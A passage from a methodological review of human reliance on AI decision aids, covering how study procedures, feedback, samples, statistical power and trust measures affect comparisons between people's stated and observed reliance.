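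Having people answer alone before they see the aid's advice can therefore bias the gap between stated and observed reliance in either direction. If people say how they would use an aid in everyday life but must answer alone first in the study, they may follow the aid less than they otherwise would, as the radiologists did, or more, as these participants did when the AI was wrong. It is safest to describe the procedure in the question and use the same one when observing behaviour.

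### Simulated aids and missing feedback

Seven of the 22 reviewed studies used a simulated aid and 15 used a real one. Simulation lets researchers decide how often the aid is wrong. Spillner and colleagues simulated their aid because real models could predict the students' outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, so participants would have had little reason to disagree with them.

A drawback of the simulated aid is that the researchers picked its errors at random. A real aid may make recognisable errors, for example about students who change courses, and its users can learn to overrule it in those cases. Random errors have no such pattern, so people can follow a simulated aid's wrong advice more often than they would follow a real aid's. People who base their forecasts on chatbots they know may then underestimate how often they will follow the simulated aid's wrong advice.

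Even with a real aid, people find it hard to learn when to rely on it if nobody tells them which answers were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session with 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions with feedback, and none randomly varied whether people received it.

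Berger and colleagues compared the performance of people working with AI to that of the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (an effect of −0.31, on a scale similar to Cohen's d). When they received both, it tended to do better (0.30), but the interval included zero. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may not be the cause, because the studies also differed in other ways.

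This evidence concerns performance, but the same lack of feedback also affects the comparison between stated and observed reliance. Without feedback, people judge an aid largely by how often it agrees with them. Their early forecasts of their own reliance can then look accurate because they have little reason to change how they use the aid. With feedback, people learn about the aid's mistakes or strengths, and their behaviour can move away from what they first said. People who state their intentions at the end can take this experience into account, so feedback may widen the gap between statements and behaviour for early statements and leave it unchanged for late ones.

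Averages can hide changes in reliance during a session. Suppose someone forecasts that they will follow 60% of an aid's advice, then follows 40% in the first half of the session and 80% in the second. Their average matches the forecast, although the forecast was off by 20 percentage points in each half. Only three of the ten studies with feedback examined how people's use of AI changed over the session.

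### Crowd workers and practitioners

Twenty of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* recruited novices, mostly members of the public or online crowd workers. The other two recruited people with experience of the field or of AI. Twenty studies used a two-step procedure, in which participants had to give their own answer first, so at least 18 studies combined this procedure with novices. Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from laypeople who followed this procedure.

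Crowd workers often receive a fixed fee, which rewards finishing quickly. In a one-step procedure, the quickest way to finish is to accept the advice without thinking, so low effort raises observed reliance. In a two-step procedure, the quickest way is to repeat the first answer, so low effort lowers observed reliance. The same participants could therefore seem to rely on the aid more than they said in a one-step experiment and less than they said in a two-step experiment.

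Practitioners have more at stake, because they may have to answer for a bad decision. They also know the situations a question about their work refers to, so they can probably predict their behaviour better than someone who has to imagine the job. But a practitioner who plans to check every recommendation may not have time on a busy day. An experiment without time pressure would miss that part of the gap between stated and observed reliance.

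Knowledge of the subject can also affect people's stated trust without changing their behavior. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people who rated their own knowledge of the task as low trusted the AI less but relied on it about as much as everyone else. If researchers survey experts and observe novices, or the reverse, they may find a gap between stated and observed reliance that comes from differences between the samples.

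### Matching the question to the behaviour

Ajzen and Fishbein's *principle of correspondence* can help with many of these problems. According to this principle, a statement predicts behaviour best when both concern the same action, target, context and time. The question "Do you rely on the scanner?" specifies only the scanner. A better question for the airport screener might specify the action (opening a bag), the target (a bag that this scanner has marked), the context (a crowded checkpoint) and the time (the next shift).

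Wood and colleagues scored each test in their review out of 4, giving one point for each element on which the question matched the behaviour. The average score was 2.3. Asking a question did not change behaviour more when the match was closer, which suggests that researchers can ask precise questions without increasing this effect. They did not examine whether a closer match made the answers better predictors of behaviour.

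The action a study examines can considerably affect how much reliance it finds. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people were more likely to refuse AI altogether when they considered letting it act for them than when they considered asking its advice on the same task. Behaviour differed similarly in the market experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), where adoption of a pricing algorithm was consistently higher when it recommended prices than when people handed the decision over to it. Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the round and the version. Someone who says they would "use" such an algorithm could mean either getting its recommendations or letting it set prices.

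Suppose researchers want to predict the switch rate in the student support task. A vague item would be "I would rely on this AI system", rated from 1 to 7. A version that corresponds to the behaviour would be:

"You will now judge 15 students, first alone and then with the AI's prediction. When the AI disagrees with your first answer, in what percentage of cases will you change your answer to match?"

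| Element | Vague item | Rewritten item |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Relying, which could mean considering the advice or adopting it | Changing an answer to match the AI's |
| Target | The system as a whole | Predictions that contradict the first answer |
| Context | Not specified | Judging student records, with a first answer given alone |
| Time | Not specified | The next 15 cases |

The answer is a percentage, so researchers can subtract it directly from the observed switch rate.

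The rewritten item may predict what people do in the next 15 cases, but it is little help in predicting whether a support office would keep using the system for a year. To study that, researchers would need to ask about a year of office work and then observe it.

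## How many participants and trials does a reliance study need?

Researchers can miss a real difference if they test too few people, even with a precise question and a matching task. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, 80% of one group and 61% of another switched to the model's answer, but the 19-point gap was not significant. If the true gap is 19 points, an experiment with 37 people in each group has slightly less than a 50% chance of finding a significant difference. With about 90 people in each group, the chance is 80%.

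*Statistical power* is the probability that a study yields a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. The usual target is 80%, according to *Small, Medium, Large?* (Ortloff, Martius and colleagues, 2025), a review of research presented at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Even at 80% power, a study has a one in five chance of missing a real effect of the given size. Power also depends on the size of that effect. With 90 people per group, it is 80% for a gap between 61% and 80%, but only about 30% for a gap between 61% and 71%. The *smallest detectable effect* is the smallest effect that a study of a given size would detect with a chosen power, here always 80%.

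### From a gap in reliance to a number of people

Suppose people follow an average of 50% of an aid's recommendations after reading one description of it and 60% after reading another. The standard deviation within each group is 20 points, so d is 0.5. The observed gap will differ from 10 points by chance. Its typical error, called the *standard error*, is 20 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people per group. With 64 people per group, the standard error is 3.5 points.

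The gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is 6.9 points here. To have an 80% chance of observing a gap that large, researchers need a true gap another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 9.9 points. A true gap of 10 points is therefore just large enough. The general formula is:

n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| Effect size d | Gap in reliance, if the standard deviation is 20 points | People per group |
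|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | about 64 |
| 0.35 | 7 points | about 130 |
| 0.2 | 4 points | about 393 |

These numbers are up to two higher than the formula gives, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. Solving the formula for d gives the smallest detectable effect, 2.8 × √(2/n).

For a correlation r, the total number of people is:

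n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

A study needs about 347 participants to detect a correlation of .15, the average Patton found between trust and dependence. Only one study in Patton's table was that large, with 360 participants. The others had between 6 and 120.

### Measuring the same people twice

Researchers need fewer people if each person experiences both conditions, because stable differences between people then cancel out. *Bloom* (2025), a study of how language models could help people change their behaviour, reports that detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes 34 people if each experiences both conditions and 128 if they are split between two groups. For d = 0.3, the numbers are 90 and 352.

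Within persons, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. It equals the ordinary d only if people's scores in the two conditions correlate at .5. The higher the correlation, the fewer participants a within-person study needs. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) assumes a correlation of .5 and calculates that it needs only 30 people for six conditions with 95% power. But in a within-person study, using one version of an aid may affect how people use the next.

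Researchers can also use a within-person comparison to check whether people rely on an aid as much as they forecast. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for forecasts and 22 points for observed rates, and the two correlate at .39. The gap between a person's forecast and observed rate then has a standard deviation of about 23 points, so researchers need roughly 170 people to detect an average gap of 5 points. If they ask one group for forecasts and observe another, they need more than 270 people in each group.

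Adjusting for a measurement taken before the experimental change can also increase power. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after discussing it with an AI, another person or nobody. Those with an adviser first named a provisional amount, which accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final amounts. Adjusting for this provisional amount lowered the smallest detectable gap between the two adviser groups from about £8 to about £4.40. In a reliance study, a few trials before the groups receive different versions of the aid could serve the same purpose.

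### Why interactions need more people

An *interaction* is a difference between two effects. Suppose a new description raises novices' reliance by a d of 0.5 and doesn't change experts'. Researchers can detect the effect on novices with 128 novices. To show that it differs from the effect on experts, they need about 500 people in total, because they have to fill four groups instead of two and estimate two effects, each with its own error. If the description raises experts' reliance by half as much as novices', they need about 2,000.

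Testing whether a condition changes behaviour more than stated intentions is a comparison of the same kind. Researchers may find a significant effect on behaviour and no significant effect on intentions, but such results can differ by chance even when the two effects are equal. They have to test the difference itself. If the same people provide both measures, the formula is:

n per group = 4(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / (difference between the two effect sizes)²

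If the within-group correlation (r) between stated intentions and behaviour is .15, and the condition changes behaviour by d = 0.5 but does not change intentions, researchers need about 107 people per group to show that intentions changed less than behaviour. If intentions change by d = 0.25, they need about 427. In that case, a study with 64 people per group could detect the change in behaviour but would probably not show that intentions had changed less.

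*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulated data to choose a sample of 340 people in four groups. This gave 82% power to detect a small interaction among the type of AI support, the true answer to each case and the accuracy of the model. Each person sees cases with different true answers and so provides part of the comparison, which helps explain why 340 people could be enough.

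### What repeated trials buy

So far, the calculations have treated each person's reliance rate as known. But someone who follows half of an aid's recommendations on average will, about a third of the time, follow either three or fewer or seven or more out of ten.

*Measurement reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people. (Variance is the standard deviation squared.) Suppose people's true reliance rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of the true rates is 0.2², or 0.04. In one yes-or-no trial, everyone scores either 0 or 1, which gives a total variance of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The measurement reliability of one trial is therefore 0.04/0.25, or .16. The other 0.21 of the variance is chance, and averaging over k trials divides it by k:

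measurement reliability = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21/k)

Ten trials give .66 and thirty give .85. Chance also hides part of any relationship between behaviour and statements, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed r = true r × √(measurement reliability of the statement × measurement reliability of the behaviour)

A comparison of average reliance between groups shrinks in a similar way. The true gap stays the same, but chance spreads the individual scores more widely, so d falls:

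observed d = true d × √(measurement reliability of the behaviour)

The table shows both effects for a true correlation of .50, a true d of 0.50 and a questionnaire with a measurement reliability of .70.

| Trials per person | Measurement reliability of behaviour | Observed r | People needed to detect it | Observed d | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .16 | .17 | 278 | 0.20 | 393 |
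| 10 | .66 | .34 | 67 | 0.41 | 96 |
| 30 | .85 | .39 | 51 | 0.46 | 74 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .42 | 43 | 0.50 | 63 |

Most of the benefit of adding trials comes from the first ten. Even with unlimited trials, the observed correlation stays well below .50 because the questionnaire is still imperfect. The attenuation formula can also be used to estimate how much a published correlation might understate the true one. With a questionnaire reliability of .70 and ten trials, an observed correlation of .15 would correspond to a true correlation of .22, which is still weak.

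Adding trials makes a measure more reliable only if those trials count towards it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants made ten loan decisions with an AI that was right 70% of the time, so over-reliance could be measured only on the three wrong recommendations. If over-reliance varies between people as in the example, three trials give a reliability of only .36. In Spillner and colleagues' study, four of the 15 predictions were wrong, which gives .43. Relative self-reliance uses even fewer trials, because it covers only disagreements with the AI.

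### Why trials cannot replace people

Each group needs at least 63 people, however many trials each person completes, as the last column of the table shows. Additional trials measure these participants' reliance on the aid more precisely, but they do not show whether the participants are typical. If one group of ten happens to include several people who trust machines, testing them a thousand times will not correct the imbalance.

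Researchers can find effects that don't exist if they analyze answers as though each came from a different person. Suppose a study has two groups of ten people, each person completes 100 trials, and the conditions have no effect. If the researchers treat the 1,000 answers in each group as independent, they calculate a standard error of 2.2 points. The true standard error is 9.2 points, because answers from the same person resemble one another. About 63% of such studies would falsely report a significant difference, instead of the intended 5%.

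*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) avoids this mistake by basing its main test on the number of people, 20 (ten with each interface), rather than the 238 observations collected from them. The paper describes the study as large enough to detect "medium-to-large" effects. This is generous, because the smallest detectable d with ten people per group is about 1.3, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

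### Why small studies exaggerate effects

A small study can produce a significant result only if the observed effect is large. Suppose the true d is 0.3 and researchers test 20 people per group. They need an observed d of more than 0.6 for significance, so any significant result in the right direction is at least twice the true effect. About 15% of such studies will get one, and the average d among those results will be about 0.8. With 175 people per group, the average significant d would be about 0.34. If journals and researchers favour significant results, the published effects from small studies will be too large on average. Ortloff and colleagues list this among the harms of underpowered research.

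The exaggeration carries over when researchers use an observed effect to plan the next study. The database study found a d of about 0.89, and its power calculation showed that 21 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of that size. But with ten people per group, the confidence interval around that estimate runs from about 0 to 1.8.

Pilot studies have the same weakness. If a pilot gives a d of 0.5 but the true effect is 0.3, a main study planned for 80% power, with 64 people per group, has only about 40%. It is also often unclear what a pilot was. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026) found in *What Do We Mean by “Pilot Study”* that CHI papers routinely use pilots to justify design decisions, although the field has no shared definition of a pilot.

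### The samples researchers have used

Two of the earliest studies in Patton's table are by John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) and by Bonnie Muir and Moray (1996). Lee and Moray's correlations come from 18 people and Muir and Moray's from 6. The highest correlation in the table, .71, is one of Muir and Moray's, but its confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .97. With six people, even a correlation of .8 would not have been significant.

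*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) shows how a small sample can complicate a study. Participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 pictures alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose some of a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone actually received £4.50.

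Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed 52, with 24 in the low-stakes group and 28 in the high-stakes group. The smallest detectable d with these group sizes is about 0.78. Johnson had expected high stakes to reduce over-reliance, but the high-stakes group followed wrong advice more often, and the difference only just reached significance. Relative self-reliance, which covers some of the same decisions, had a median of 33% in the high-stakes group and 42% in the low-stakes group. This difference had the same reported effect size as the difference in over-reliance, but its p value was .054. A few different answers could have changed which of the two results was significant.

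With the AI's help, the high-stakes group also took longer over each diagnosis. Johnson reports this difference as significant with a d of 0.44, but in groups of this size, d has to reach about 0.56 to be significant in the two-sided test Johnson describes.

A further analysis covered individual decisions in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, the odds of keeping the right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. High stakes multiplied that odds ratio by 0.32, which brings it to about 1. By these estimates, extra time made almost no difference in the high-stakes group, although Johnson describes people in that group as deferring more to wrong advice when they took longer. The multiplier is also very uncertain, with an interval from about 0.13 to 0.78.

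Johnson gives no reason for the sample size. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* reports a power analysis using data from an earlier exploratory study but does not state the effect that the new study was meant to detect. Yu and colleagues chose the sample sizes for all three of their studies to give 80% power to detect the effects found in pilots. Maier and colleagues recruited 150 people per condition and another 150 to act as advisers, but their main text includes no power calculation.

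The clearest justification for a sample size comes from *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team at a bank and rated how responsible a human member was. The other member was either an AI or a second human. The researchers had no precise earlier estimate of the effect, so they aimed to detect a d of 0.35, which they considered small to moderate. They calculated that they needed 130 people per group for 80% power and raised this to 150 to allow for technical problems with online samples. Their four studies had 302, 602, 296 and 601 participants.

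| Study | People | Smallest detectable effect | Basis for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray, 1996 | 6 | r of about .92 | None given in Patton's table |
| Lee and Moray, 1992 | 18 | r of about .62 | None given in Patton's table |
| Johnson | 52 | d of about 0.78 | None given |
| *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* | 134 | d of about 0.48 | Power analysis of exploratory data |
| Maier and colleagues | 150 per condition | d of about 0.32 | No calculation in the main text |
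| Nyilasy and colleagues | about 150 per group | d of about 0.32 | Target d of 0.35, plus a margin |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,691 (498, 1,601 and 592) | d of about 0.25, 0.18 and 0.26 | Pilot effects |

The values of d are for comparing two groups without adjusting for earlier measurements. The values for Yu and colleagues are based on the assumption that the groups in each main comparison were equal in size. The middle value is for the 1,001 people in the second study who completed tasks with or without AI.

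An effect below the smallest detectable one can still be significant, but researchers can't count on it. Nyilasy and colleagues' first study found a d of 0.24, which was just significant. Their fourth study returned to a discrimination scenario and found a d of 0.46 for people who imagined themselves in the team. It measured responsibility with three questions instead of one. By the attenuation formula, a d of 0.46 with three questions would be about 0.41 with one, so better measurement would explain only a small part of the increase. Chance could explain the rest, since the confidence interval for the first result runs from about 0.01 to 0.47.

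### Planning for a "medium" effect

Many researchers plan for the effect size that the statistician Jacob Cohen called "medium". For two groups, this is a d of 0.5, or equivalently an f of 0.25. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of AI support for people who monitor drones, uses this value and arrives at 271 participants for 95% power. In a simple two-group comparison, raising power from 80% to 95% takes about two-thirds more people.

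The d and f scales are easy to confuse because their numbers are similar. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a d of 0.25 as medium, but that is the medium value for f. Detecting a d of 0.25 between two groups takes about 250 people in each. The paper's required sample sizes range from 100 to 286 across its tests, and a study needs the largest to have enough power for all of them.

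A medium effect is also an optimistic assumption in this field. Patton's average correlation corresponds to a d of about 0.3, and *Not all AI is created equal* reports an average difference of d = 0.21 between reactions to AI and to humans. A study designed to have 80% power for a d of 0.5 has only about 20% power for a d of 0.21.

Adding conditions can leave few participants in each group, even when the total sample is large. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) calculates a minimum of 242 people for a medium effect across eight groups. The researchers aimed for 90% power and lowered the significance threshold from .05 to .01 because they were testing several hypotheses. That sample is enough to compare two halves of the participants, but each group has only about 30 people. Two groups of 30 can detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or larger, even with the usual threshold of .05.

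*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) instead sets 42 participants per group and multiplies by 18 combinations of conditions to reach 756. The 42 looks too low. The paper specifies an effect size of 0.3 on w, a scale used for categorical choices, and the usual formula gives 7.84/0.3², or about 88 people.

Researchers also have to recruit more people than they plan to analyse. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, 313 people started the study, and the final analysis included 134. Most of the others were ineligible, dropped out, ignored instructions or failed checks. In the second study of *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, researchers excluded 209 of 551 participants. Of the 196 who failed attention checks, 130 were in the group without AI support. The researchers recruited until every group had at least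 85 eligible people, which preserved the study's power but couldn't ensure that the groups remained comparable, because people who passed the checks without AI support may have been unusually attentive.

### What surveys of the field found

The broadest surveys of sample size cover all of human-computer interaction, not just reliance. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 CHI conference. The most common sample size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. These figures include interviews and other qualitative work, to which power calculations don't apply.

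Caine concluded that many of the quantitative studies were too small to detect even large effects. As evidence, the paper gives a power of .49 for a within-subjects comparison with 17 people, the average for such experiments in person. By the standard calculation, however, .49 is the power to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5). Power for a large effect (d = 0.8) would be about .87. The problem was worse for in-person experiments that compared separate groups, which averaged only 26 people in total. With two groups of 13, the smallest detectable d is about 1.1. Remote experiments that compared separate groups averaged 236 people, enough to detect a d of about 0.37 with two groups.

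Ortloff and colleagues used a language model to extract statistics from 1,692 quantitative CHI papers published between 2019 and 2023. The median sample was 40 people, which is enough to detect a d of about 0.9 when they are split into two groups. They also cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used a power analysis.

Security research has a similar problem. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) calculates the highest power that each study could have reached by using its whole sample for a single comparison of two groups. Most samples had fewer than 100 people. About half of the studies could have reached 80% power for a medium effect, and almost none could have for a small one.

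Researchers can start from the smallest difference in reliance that would matter in practice, instead of a conventional label. Suppose the managers of the airport checkpoint would change screener training if a new scanner display altered the share of marked bags that screeners open by 5 percentage points. If screeners vary as much as in the earlier example, researchers who observe ten bags per screener need about 383 screeners for each display. With thirty bags each, they need about 295. If they could measure every screener's rate perfectly, they would still need about 250.

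## Do people who say they rely more actually rely more?

People who express more trust in an automated aid tend to rely on it slightly more, but their trust ratings poorly predict who will rely on it most. Nearly all of this evidence concerns trust, and far fewer studies have compared each person's stated intentions with what that person then did.

The main source on trust is Patton and Wickens's review. Its earlier version, in Patton's dissertation, lists every correlation, so readers can check the average. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of a related annual conference. Studies needed a trust questionnaire, given at any point, and a direct record of how often people used the aid or agreed with it. Patton excluded papers that reported only the accuracy of people's decisions, and could not use many others that measured both trust and behaviour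 but did not report enough statistics.

That left 25 correlations from ten papers, ranging from −.23 to .71. Patton gives their average as .15. At that level, the more trusting person in a random pair would rely more on the aid about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Does the average hold up?

Patton's average of .15 counts all 25 correlations equally, although Patton calls it weighted. Weighting the correlations by number of participants gives .16.

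A more serious problem is that many of the correlations come from the same people. One paper supplies five of them, two from 360 participants and three from groups of 120, which are probably the same 360 people divided up. Another paper supplies six. Lee and Moray's study supplies three, all from 18 people. The last two papers therefore account for nine of the 25 correlations, and those nine average about −.05. Counting each paper once reduces their influence and raises the overall average:

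| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All 25 correlations, counted equally | .15 |
| Weighted by number of participants | .16 |
| Without the studies of 6 and 18 people | .18 |
| With one missing correlation added as zero | .14 |
| One average for each of the ten papers | .23 |

The missing correlation is from Wiczorek and Meyer's *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019). According to Patton, they reported the correlation for reliance in the narrow sense (.31) but not the one for compliance, which wasn't significant. With 80 participants, a non-significant correlation must lie between about −.22 and .22. Any value in that range would leave the overall average between .13 and .15.

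Small samples explain the most extreme results but not all of the variation. Among samples of more than 50 people, the correlations range from −.22 to .45, which is too wide a range to be due to chance alone. Trust probably matters more with some aids and tasks than with others. This variation also makes the average correlation of .23 uncertain, with a confidence interval from about .07 to .38.

None of these figures is corrected for measurement error. The correction that raised .15 to .22 in the earlier example would raise .23 to about .33. Studies with more trials need less correction, and Wiczorek and Meyer's participants made 200 decisions with the aid. The relationship is therefore positive but modest, perhaps somewhat stronger than Patton's average. It is still far too weak for researchers to use trust ratings instead of observing behaviour.

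### Do people who trust an aid check it less?

Patton analysed monitoring separately, using four correlations between trust and how much people looked at the automation or sought information to check it, which average −.14. In one study, participants could click to reveal more information before they accepted or rejected the aid's suggestion, and the more trusting participants did so more often (.35). Patton considered this a different behaviour from a quick glance. Without that correlation the average is −.31, so people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less.

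On this basis, Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, because two of the three remaining correlations come from the same 35 people and the third from 6. The correlation of −.25 in the larger sample has a confidence interval of about −.54 to .09.

### Dermatologists and an AI for skin lesions

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked a much larger group of practitioners, 223 dermatologists, to judge 24 images of skin lesions by placing a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". The dermatologists answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could move the slider. They knew the AI was right about 80% of the time, but not which five of its answers were wrong. Afterwards they rated their trust on five statements,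 such as "I believe in the system."

Among the dermatologists, trust explained 5.8% of the variation in weight of advice, a correlation of about .24. Spillner and colleagues found almost the same correlation, .25, among people who judged student records. Each extra point on the dermatologists' five-point trust scale went with an increase of only 0.05 in weight of advice. Compared with a dermatologist who gave the AI the lowest rating, one who gave it the highest would therefore move closer to its answer by about a fifth of the gap between their first answer and the AI's.

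Küper and colleagues also report that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 21% of the variation in relative self-reliance. These figures are much too high. The accompanying test statistics imply 5.9% and 4.4%, whose square roots are .24 and .21, so the paper appears to have reported correlations as percentages without squaring them.

More trusting dermatologists were more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right, but also more likely to give up their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

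### A correlation that does not add up

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) report a stronger relationship. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants decided whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third received no real explanation. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence.

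Participants used the model's verdict in 73% of cases when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. After the last claim, they rated ten statements about the system. Their total scores correlated at .425 with how often they had used its verdicts. Within the three groups, however, the reported correlations were all negative:

| Group | Average trust (10 to 50) | Verdicts used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
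| Uncertainty explained | 33.4 | 52% | −.35 |
| Verdict explained | 33.9 | 58% | −.17 |
| No explanation | 32.0 | 54% | −.35 |
| Everyone | not reported | 55% | .425 |

A correlation can be negative in every group and positive overall, but only if the groups differ greatly. For example, one group might trust and use the system far more than the others. Combining the groups could then produce a positive correlation between trust and use, even if the more trusting people within each group used the system less.

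That can't have happened here, because the groups had similar averages. Based on the reported tests, the differences between groups could have changed the overall correlation by only about .01. If the group correlations are right, the overall correlation should be around −.3. Reversing their signs doesn't solve the problem either, because the overall correlation could then be at most about .36.

So at least some of these figures must be wrong. A positive relationship seems more likely, because people with lower trust also reported using the evidence more. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Even so, .425 is not good evidence that the relationship was stronger here than in other studies.

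### Is the score trust, belief or intention?

Warren and colleagues call the total score "subjective trust". Six of the ten statements are about the system's competence, its honesty or its developers' motives. The other four are much closer to stated intentions, because they are about depending on the system's information or acting on it, for example "I would not hesitate to use the information the AI system supplied to me".

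*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis by one of the researchers, Jingyi Sun, calls this score "subjective reliance" and repeats all four correlations. From the same results, a reader of the paper might conclude that an attitude predicted behaviour, and a reader of the thesis that people had described their own reliance fairly well. The researchers could separate these possibilities by reporting a correlation for each set of statements.

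The label "reliance" can cause similar confusion elsewhere. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, describes a scale of "reliance behaviors" by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. A questionnaire like this can capture ways of working that an agreement rate misses, but researchers need to compare the answers with a record of what people did. The review recommends measuring trust, reliance and dependency separately.

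### How well do stated intentions predict reliance?

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a trust scale that comes close to measuring intentions. It defines trust as a "willingness to follow health advice from an AI" that a person expects to help them. In the main test, 385 people in the United Kingdom each read about a patient's symptoms and chose emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. They then saw advice from an AI, chose again and filled in the scale.

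Reliance was more strongly associated with scores on the new scale than with scores on existing general trust scales. This fits the principle of correspondence, because the new scale concerns the specific advice people had just received. But participants gave their ratings after their final choice, so the result doesn't show how well an intention stated beforehand would have predicted that choice.

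Psychologists know much more about how well intentions predict behaviour in other areas of life. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses, covering 422 studies, and found an average correlation of .53 between intentions and behaviour, which means intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. In about 68% of randomly chosen pairs of people, the person with the stronger intention would do more of the behaviour.

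This benchmark is useful but probably optimistic for decision aids. Many of the studies behind it measured behaviour by asking people about it, which can make what people say seem to match what they do more closely. People are also often familiar with the behaviours studied, such as exercising, whereas someone in a reliance experiment may never have used the aid before.

The research on trust can't fill the gap. In McGrath and colleagues' studies, a single trust item correlated with intention at up to .92. Suppose that trust correlates at .85 with intention and at .20 with behaviour. If trust affects behaviour only through intention, as in the simplest version of Lee and See's chain, the correlation between intention and behaviour is:

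.20 / .85 = .24

That would be less than half of Sheeran's average, but it assumes the chain holds. Without that assumption, the two correlations allow the one between intention and behaviour to be anywhere from about −.35 to .69, which includes Sheeran's .53. To find the actual value, researchers have to measure intentions and behaviour in the same people.

### Does a person's first choice predict better than a questionnaire?

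*Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) tested whether people's early behaviour predicts their later behaviour better than a questionnaire does. It re-analysed three experiments in which participants searched buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Wearing the gear took a little time, but meeting a threat without it lost participants much more.

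Before starting, participants filled in a 12-item inventory of their general disposition to trust. Gurney and colleagues compared these scores with a much simpler measure, which was whether participants followed the robot's first recommendation. The table shows how each was related to the share of later recommendations that people followed, after allowing for the experimental conditions:

| Participants | Later recommendations | Followed the first recommendation | One extra point on the inventory |
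|---|---|---|---|
| 198 online workers | 23 | +8.6 percentage points | +0.7 (not significant) |
| 49 military cadets | 119 | +4.3 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| 148 online workers | 44 | +11.5 | −5.2 |

The first choice significantly predicted reliance in all three experiments. The inventory did not predict reliance in two of them, and in the third, people with a more trusting disposition followed fewer recommendations, the opposite of what researchers expected. Inventory scores did not predict the first choice in any experiment.

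The comparison favours behaviour, because the inventory's items are about people in general and don't mention robots. One item is "In general, most folks keep their promises." The first choice, however, involves the same action and context as later choices, and usually the same target. A fairer comparison would use a question about how often the participant expects to follow this robot's recommendations.

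The inventory also came from research on online shopping. Its developers had tested it against how likely people said they were to do things such as buy from a website, without observing whether they did them.

Even the first choice left most later behaviour unexplained, adding between 3 and 12 percentage points to the variation that the statistical models explained. This is partly because one yes-or-no choice is a very imprecise measure of a person. But more observations didn't always improve prediction. The cadets' behaviour across all 15 buildings of the first mission did not predict what they did in the other seven missions. They worked with a different robot on each mission, so what they learned about one may not have applied much to the next.

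### What else determines whether people rely on an aid?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that trust is a broad impression of an aid, while reliance involves a decision in each case. When making that decision, people can compare the aid with their own ability. For example, Ana rates her trust in an aid at 6 out of 7 and her confidence in her own judgement at 7. Ben rates his trust at 4 and his self-confidence at 2. Ben may rely on the aid more than Ana does, although he trusts it less.

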